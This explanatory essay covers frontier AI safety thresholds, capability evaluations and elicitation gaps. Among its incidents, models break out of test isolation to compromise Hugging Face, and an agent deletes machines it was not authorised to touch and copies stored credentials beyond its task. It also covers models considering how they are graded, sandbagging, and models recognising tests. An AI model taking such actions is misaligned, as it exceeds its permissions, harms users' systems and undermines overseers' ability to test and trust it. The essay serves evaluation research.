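# Incidental evidence and capability thresholds: what unplanned AI behaviour shows when it contradicts formal tests

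## How capability thresholds are defined and tested

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the abilities that would make its models dangerous and commits to protective measures for models that have them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such a document, and four more later made the same promise. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework requires the developer to strengthen its safeguards or pause.

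Developers decide whether a model has reached a threshold mostly from structured evaluations, which are tests with tasks and scoring set in advance. Models also show abilities when nobody has set out to measure them. In 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. This kind of evidence is called incidental, and it can contradict formal test results. Whether it should then change a model's classification depends largely on how developers word their thresholds and how closely the tests match that wording.

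### From a harm scenario to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is a convenient example because it sets out each step from the imagined harm to the protective measure. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, although it had begun rewriting it in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

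Defining a capability threshold starts with a threat model, an account of how a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability area only if the risk meets five criteria: there is a plausible causal path to the harm, the harm is severe, people could not already cause it with the tools of 2021, its effects are immediate or irremediable, and OpenAI can measure the capability. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

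OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for abilities that meet all five of its criteria, one of which is that the ability can be measured. Other abilities that concern OpenAI go on a separate list of "Research Categories", which have no such thresholds. The list includes carrying out a long series of actions without a person's direction, replicating and resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. Unplanned events often display these abilities. When a model escapes a test environment, for example, the event is evidence about its autonomy and its treatment of safeguards, but OpenAI has no threshold for either.

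Each area that OpenAI tracks has two levels. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Because a Critical finding can stop a company's most valuable project, how the company reaches one deserves close attention.

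OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold itself. Slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials or assessments by outside experts, then check what the automated tests seem to show. Staff compile the results into a report, an internal committee reviews it, and company leaders decide which safeguards to apply.

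### The wording of the thresholds

The table condenses the six levels in OpenAI's framework.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human intervention |
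| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | The model builds attacks on unknown flaws across many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | The model has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold over 2024 for several months |

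The arguments of 2026 depend on the exact wording of the Critical level for cybersecurity. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and that has no fix yet, and an exploit is a working method of attacking through a flaw. A model meets the definition if it has either of two abilities. The first is to find and build, when equipped with tools, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without ...". The second is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has supplied only a high-level goal.

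Most of the qualifying words are open to argument. OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no list of systems that count as critical. A hardened system is one that its owner has worked to secure, but security comes in degrees, and the High level already covers targets that are "reasonably" hardened. "Without human intervention" is even harder to interpret, because somebody always installs the tools, allots the computing time and decides when to stop. If an engineer restarts a run that has got stuck, whether the model needed help depends on how strictly the phrase is read.

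If a model breaks into one well-defended company during a test, two readers can disagree about whether it has met the definition without either misreading it. One could argue that a hardened target fell to an attack that no person designed, which fits the clause about end-to-end strategies. The other could reply that one company is not "many", that the task description supplied more than a broad goal, and that the strategy was not "novel" because the model combined known techniques. People have disputed on such grounds whether GPT-5.6, a model family that OpenAI released in July 2026, belonged at Critical.

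OpenAI's paraphrase of its Critical threshold is looser than the formal definition. On 1 September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it would designate as Critical in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* says that a suitably equipped model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". That wording would allow a person to choose the targets and check on progress. It also omits the definition's phrase "of all severity levels". The paraphrase is some evidence that OpenAI reads its definition in this less demanding way, although it was written for the general public and does not amend the framework.

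Another complaint is about the gap between the levels. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High cyber level "pretty vague" and the Critical level "extremely high". It adds that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates anything, and a threshold based on automation could miss that stage.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their thresholds differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces passages from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All twelve developers reserve the right to revise their documents, so the terms below are current as of December 2025.

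Anthropic's capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons include CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. It reaches CBRN-4 if it can "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams. The definitions make it fairly clear who receives the help at each level, but not how much help counts or how "significantly" differs from "substantially".

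Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, its staff identify the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. They sort the levels into misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment, which covers models that act against their developers' intentions. A model reaches the first level for weapons when its help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so an assessor has to judge how many people would try to cause harm and how often they would succeed, as well as what the model can do. Even a striking demonstration of ability, planned or unplanned, is not enough on its own to make that estimate.

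Some developers have tried to make their thresholds less vague by using numbers. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft, by contrast, argues in its framework that qualitative thresholds leave room for judgement while understanding of these risks is still developing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. People can check a score without arguing over wording, but the score measures performance on a test rather than the danger itself.

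### Testing a stand-in

Nobody can test the High biological level directly, because that would mean giving novices a model and waiting to see whether they made a weapon. The cyber levels raise a milder version of the same problem, since most real critical systems belong to somebody else. Developers therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe to set and which a dangerous model should do well on, given some theory of what makes the real task difficult.

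OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, provides an example. OpenAI's theory is that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially the knowledge that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. One of its tests for this skill is TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication so that a model could not simply recall them. For each procedure, they wrote three questions that each introduce a realistic mistake and describe the failed result. The model has to identify and correct the mistake.

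Twelve independent experts with doctorates sat the same test. OpenAI took the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold, so a model that scores above it does better than roughly four in five of those experts. Sol scored 48.0%, or about 75 of the 156 questions, compared with about 57 at the threshold.

The score shows that the model can answer written questions better than most of a small group of specialists. The High level concerns how far the model could help a beginner make a weapon, and a model that beats specialists on a written test could still be poor at guiding a beginner through lab work. With twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and a different dozen could have moved that score by several points. The choice of the 80th percentile is also a judgement, since nothing in the definition of High favours it over the median.

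ProtocolQA, a companion test, has 108 similar questions about well-known published procedures. The pass mark was 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists' scores, and Sol fell short with 43.5%. Sol's scores on the two tests differ by less than five points, but the pass marks differ by almost eighteen. Sol passed one test and failed the other mainly because the experts did better on published procedures.

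OpenAI ran four such tests for the High level, and its models passed the indicative threshold on three. It suspected that two of those three were saturated, meaning that models now score so high that the test no longer separates them. Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI attributed to possible saturation and noise. A score of 48% is low for a saturated test, unless many of the remaining questions are unanswerable or badly marked. OpenAI concluded that it should treat all three models as High as a precaution, though further laboratory studies might change that. This is a precautionary classification, in which the developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot show that the model has not.

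The finding that the models were below Critical in biology is a rule-out, a conclusion that a model is below a threshold because it failed tests chosen to detect that level. OpenAI used three tests of biological design, and none of its models reached the indicative threshold on any of them. One test requires the model to design DNA sequences that beat those from a freely available design program 90% of the time. OpenAI based that figure on a survey of twenty experts and the judgement of its own specialists, on the hypothesis that a real shift in ability would show up only at a high win rate. Another test sets the threshold at a correlation of 0.600 between predicted and measured results, which OpenAI calls preliminary, and Sol reached 0.529. The rule-out therefore depends on informed guesses by a small number of people about where danger begins.

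Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. OpenAI aims to test at the highest settings, with its best supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, because elicitation techniques keep improving. There may therefore be an elicitation gap, a difference between the test score and what the model can be made to do.

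### Who decides

OpenAI sends the test results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. If no automated test passed its indicative threshold, the group "may" conclude that the model is below High, but it does not have to. OpenAI asks for an overall judgement based on all the available evidence, so an unplanned event can count as evidence just as a benchmark result can.

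The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision if necessary.

This gives a great deal of power to people who also answer for the company's revenue. When a threshold contains words like "many" and the evidence includes an awkward event, the chief executive's reading of those words determines the classification unless the board steps in. One defence of the arrangement is that somebody has to decide and outsiders would know less. Companies can also use this discretion cautiously. In August 2026, OpenAI combined test results with expert assessments and announced in *Responding to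 the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra.

### Perplexity as a threshold

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that would leave less to interpretation. Language models learn in a first stage, pretraining, by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came at position *i*, its average loss over *N* tokens is

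L = −(1/N) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4: on average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.9 the figure is about 6.7. Lower is better, and two companies can compare results if they measure them on the same text in the same units.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. A few days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the political case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of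 Intelligence*, welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one such measure. He also quoted Tenobrus, of METR, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for the purpose but thought it much better than counting computing power, because so much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He wrote that loss is an excellent research tool and helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, and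 it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan wrote that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that any complete scheme for pacing would have to offset them.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on the size of the omission. It estimates how fast open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, improved when the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stayed the same. Their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the estimate carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it carries over, and developers would respond to a cap by putting their effort into whatever it left unrestricted.

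A more basic difficulty with using perplexity to classify models is that it gives no direct information about whether a model can break into a hospital's network. A perplexity figure implies nothing about incidents, so no incident could contradict it. A perplexity limit might slow development until safeguards catch up, but a developer would still need to describe dangerous abilities and have some way to notice them.

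### Evidence that nobody planned to collect

Incidental evidence comes from seeing a capability when nobody set out to measure it. This happens in several settings, and the conditions in each affect what an observer can infer.

Some incidental evidence appears in training. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran a monitor over the model's written reasoning and found passages in which the model considered how its work would be graded. OpenAI's system card calls this metagaming. The training tasks were meant to teach other things, so the habit was a by-product, though OpenAI was looking for it. It also matters for later tests, because a model that believes it is in a toy environment may behave more or less carefully than it would elsewhere.

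Evaluations that go wrong are a second source of evidence, and the Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full cyber ability, so the episode is better evidence of what the underlying models can do than of what the product customers receive can do.

Staff use is closer to ordinary work. Developers' employees give their newest models long tasks, often at the highest effort settings, and often run them as agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a prompt at each one. In one case in OpenAI's system card, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them under the names it had, so it picked three others without asking, shut down their active processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI warns that staff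 and customers use models differently, so how often such episodes happen inside the company is a poor guide to how often they happen outside it.

Customers supply the most evidence, and most of it comes from people who aren't trying to test the model. They use the model with its safeguards on, so their experience can reveal an ability but provides little evidence about abilities that the safeguards block. Customer use includes misuse. OpenAI designs its capability tests to approximate what a determined adversary could extract from a model, and a detected attack shows what a real adversary extracted.

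All of these observations mix capability, which is whether a model can do something, with propensity, which is how likely it is to do it. A classification has to keep the two apart. Another episode from OpenAI's staff use shows the difference. A job on a remote machine could not read its files. Sol searched the local machine for stored credentials, copied them across and restarted the job, although the user had asked only that it keep the work running. This is modest evidence of capability, since a competent engineer could do the same in a few minutes, but it is more troubling as evidence of propensity, because the model used access that nobody had authorised.

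Capability also takes less evidence to establish than propensity. A single success proves that a model can do a task under those conditions. Propensity is a rate, so measuring it requires counting the occasions on which the model could have misbehaved but did not. OpenAI found that Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, though the absolute rate stayed low.

Thresholds mostly describe capability. The European code lets developers add propensity to their risk tiers, and OpenAI considers ability and propensity together when it studies whether a model undermines safeguards or underperforms in tests. But OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity concern ability alone, so a model can do something alarming without reaching either level, or behave well and still qualify as Critical. Tests and experience can also seem to disagree only because a behaviour is rare.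 If a model takes a forbidden action once in every 100,000 tasks, a thousand test runs would have about a 99% chance of missing it, while a million customer tasks would produce about ten cases.

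## How much a failed capability test rules out

A model may fail at something it can do because it succeeds only rarely, lacks a tool, runs out of computing time, refuses the task or does badly on purpose. A failure therefore shows only that the model did not manage the task on that occasion, with those instructions, tools and computing time, whereas a single success proves that it has the ability.

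Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a successful test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failed test does not set an upper bound. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type in a cyber benchmark. Project Naptime then ran the same model in a new scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. With the new scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

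A rule-out still treats a failure as an upper bound on capability. Whether that is reasonable depends on the size of the elicitation gap, and researchers have now measured many of its causes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives a rough overall figure in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

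### Prompts and tools

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much the scaffold alone can affect results. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The simplest scaffold was a loop in which the model thinks, acts and looks at the result. The second made the model write a full plan before using any tools, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

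On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect; if those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was 6 points. The simple loop scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain some of the difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder questions. Evaluators therefore can't assume the gap will shrink as models improve.

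METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) provides evidence against some readers' suspicion that METR's general-purpose scaffolds held models back. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. For each scaffold, METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

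These findings are compatible if a poor scaffold greatly lowers a model's score while several competent ones give similar scores. An evaluator with only one scaffold can't easily tell whether it is poor. If scaffolds from other teams gave similar scores, that would be fairly good evidence that it isn't.

### Computing time and repeated attempts

Evaluators often limit a run by capping the number of tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with much higher limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Software condensed the earlier parts of each run so that the model could keep track of a long history. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budget. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, they succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million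 to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles between four and five times over that range, adding a little over five points each time, and the total gain could move a model past a capability threshold.

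AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a low token cap hurts results most on long tasks. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a cap cuts those tasks off first. AISI estimates that one of its simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that length from about 2 hours to about 14.

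Outside cybersecurity, the effect varies considerably. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, with several ways of using more computing time: raising the token budget, letting the model submit more than one answer within a run, and splitting a fixed budget between ten separate runs. The table gives the average gain in points.

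| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

On HealthBench, ten short runs raised the success rate by 28 points, although an evaluator who tried only larger budgets would conclude that the models had reached their limit. The gain comes partly from the scoring, which counts ten runs as a success if any one of them is right. A user who can't recognise the right answer gains much less. In cybersecurity an attacker usually can recognise it, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Such feedback also helps the model. On Humanity's Last Exam,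 repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it wasn't.

Extra computing time does not help without limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Thiergart wrote their paper, has itself published evidence of this. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns, with a plateau for models from every release period in its data. An evaluator can check whether a particular test has got that far. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the cap as

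g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the success rate at a given budget. If a model succeeds on 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 42% with 50 million, g is about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. They treat a value below 1 as weak remaining growth. On AISI's set of 71 short cyber tasks, all ten models were still above that value at 50 million tokens, so their scores there are lower bounds.

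### Further training

Developers train a raw language model to follow instructions and use tools before they release it. METR measured the effect of this training in March 2024, using 195 moderately easy agent tasks. Raw GPT-4 completed about 5% of them, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed about 30%. That gain was comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained another model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the 8-point increase was not statistically significant.

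METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically better once its developer has trained it competently. AISI's results weaken that conclusion for cyber tasks. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but newer models can use a hundred times as many.

To compare elicitation methods, researchers need models whose true ability they know. They train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. They have also used circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing, to make the ability harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting methods such as showing the model examples or writing the start of its answer recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but steering the model's internal activations did not. On programming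 tasks, only further training recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that they could not do the tasks.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. A red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and a blue team had to work out which two. The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals, and classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

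Further training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, which made the two groups hard to tell apart. This matters less when the goal is to rule out a capability, because the evaluator mainly needs to know how well the model can do, rather than why it did worse before.

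The demonstration had to come from the test task itself, because training on other tasks did not work. Training the model not to refuse did not work either, although it had recovered the locked programming ability in the earlier password experiments. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

### Refusals and recognised tests

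Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a test may score a refusal as a failure, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) give an example in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They gave four models from 2024 about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. They also rewrote questions in an open-ended form and kept 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but complied with only 10–15% of the open-ended requests. On those requests alone, o1 would have appeared to fail at least 85% of the time.

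OpenAI's remedy is to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, but this works only if the refusals are really gone. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta's models kept refusing in a cyber evaluation that Meta described as running "without guardrails".

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts from tests and from real use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest among that company's models.

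Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. During an ordinary task, a model with this ability may not consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and behave no differently. How much test recognition contributes to the elicitation gap is therefore unknown, and the password experiments are only a rough guide.

### What a string of failures implies

Even if an evaluator has dealt with all of these problems, chance remains. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1−*p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

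*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3/*n* approximation works for large *n* because −ln 0.05 is about 3. If all 100 attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. AISI made five attempts at each of its cyber tasks, and if all five failed, the upper bound would be about 45%.

An evaluator and an attacker can both have typical luck and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model if the attacker makes many more attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1−(1−*p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 0.001, a test of 100 runs produces no successes about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), but someone who makes 1,200 attempts succeeds at least once about 70% of the time (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.699).

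An evaluator needs 3,000 runs without a success to bring the upper bound down to 0.001. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, so this would cost about $30,000 for one task and over $2 million for a set of 71. At the same price, an attacker who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would pay about $10,000 per success, which is cheap for a criminal group if the result is a working zero-day exploit. Each failed attempt against a live system may alert the defenders, but an attacker can search a private copy of the software for flaws as often as they like.

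These formulas assume that attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same. If runs fail for a shared reason, such as a missing tool, a hundred of them may be hardly more informative than one. A standard rough correction replaces *n* with an effective number of runs,

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between runs on the same task. With 20 tasks, 5 runs each and ρ = 0.5, 100 runs count as about 33, and the upper bound rises from 3% to 9%.

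Correlation between attempts also affects an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the model always solves one task in 1,000 and never solves the others. Its average success rate is still 0.001, but an attacker who makes 1,200 attempts at a single randomly chosen task has only a 0.1% chance of any success. An attacker who tries a different randomly chosen task each time has about a 70% chance of finding one the model can solve, and can then repeat it at will. Repeated attempts therefore help mainly those attackers who vary their approach.

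A model may not produce that variety on its own. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on three of their benchmarks, over 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting similar answers. On those benchmarks, the first three or four submissions produced 90% of the gain from resubmitting.

### Forecasting rare successes

When the success rate differs from prompt to prompt, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts becomes

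1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

and a few unusually effective prompts can account for most of it. A small test will probably not include them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, developed a way to estimate how effective they would be.

The method works even if the harmful behaviour never occurs during the test. For each prompt, the researchers use the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful output, even when that probability is tiny. They then track how the highest probability, *p*, grows with the number of prompts, *n*. Each time *n* rises tenfold, −log *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in their sample and extrapolate to larger values of *n*.

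Suppose that the best prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, and the best in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If *p* is that chance, −log *p* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 would produce a harmful output about once in 460 tries, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had seen no harmful output would have good reason to expect one after release.

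Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but a clean result on 900 prompts would not by itself have given any forecast.

The forecasts depend on later prompts resembling the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and such attackers would probably do better than the forecast. The method is also harder to apply to agents, because evaluators cannot directly calculate the probability that a model will complete a 20-hour intrusion, as they can the probability of a sentence. They would have to estimate it from many expensive runs.

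### Whether a test can give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart do not think more thorough testing can solve the problem. People may invent better scaffolds and training methods after the test. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from the material in front of it while it works. Further training can reveal an ability only if evaluators have examples to train on, and they have no examples of attacks that humans haven't discovered.

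Barnett and Thiergart concede that when the concern is misuse, evaluators need only be better at drawing out a model's abilities than the people who might misuse it. Evaluators have some advantages here, such as access to versions that don't refuse and the freedom to train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators would lose these advantages if somebody stole the model's parameters. Even with them, they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss dangerous abilities.

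*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a way to bound how much harm a particular model could do in a particular setting. This is a more modest aim than bounding everything the model could ever do. The evaluator replaces each person or model that might cause harm with a substitute at least as dangerous. A red team stands in for human attackers, and the bound holds if the team is more capable than the attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent.

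The bound also holds only while the setting stays the same. Redwood suggests that developers keep the model on secure servers and repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. If the model itself might be underperforming, the evaluator trains it on tasks like those in the test. The developer then has to argue that the model would underperform on the training tasks too, that the training penalises underperformance, and that the penalty removes it.

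Redwood describes several ways the argument can fail. If there are only ten dangerous tasks to divide between training and testing, a model might underperform on just one important task that never appears in training. Human graders can't penalise poor work if they don't know what the model's best work would look like. A model that learns by trial and reward might avoid the strategies that would reveal its ability.

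Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failures proves a model could never do something, but a release decision seldom requires that proof. The developer needs to know what likely attackers could do with the model before the next test, and can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the answer changes. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw them. Project Naptime's jump from 5% to 71% is also less typical than it looks, because GPT-4 Turbo started with a setup that suited it poorly, and METR's comparison suggests that such jumps are less likely between competent scaffolds.

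Redwood's example compares labour and skill but leaves out computing budgets. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated networks by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. This required no technical skill from the operator, so an unskilled attacker with plenty of money might get more out of a model than 100 skilled contractors working under a tight token cap. A red team needs at least the budget of the attackers it represents, and the same money buys more tokens as prices fall.

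Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiments support both Redwood's proposal and its warning, because training worked when it used the test task and failed when it used other tasks. Redwood also thought that the models of its day could barely reason their way to underperforming on purpose, but that is less reassuring now that models are good at recognising tests.

Barnett and Thiergart's case is strongest for models that act on their own. Evaluators have some idea of what human attackers can do, so they can assemble a team that does it better. They know much less about what a capable model would try if nobody were directing it, and their tests will reflect what they thought of. Any rule-out that rests on a fixed set of tasks has this weakness, including OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 was below Critical in cybersecurity.

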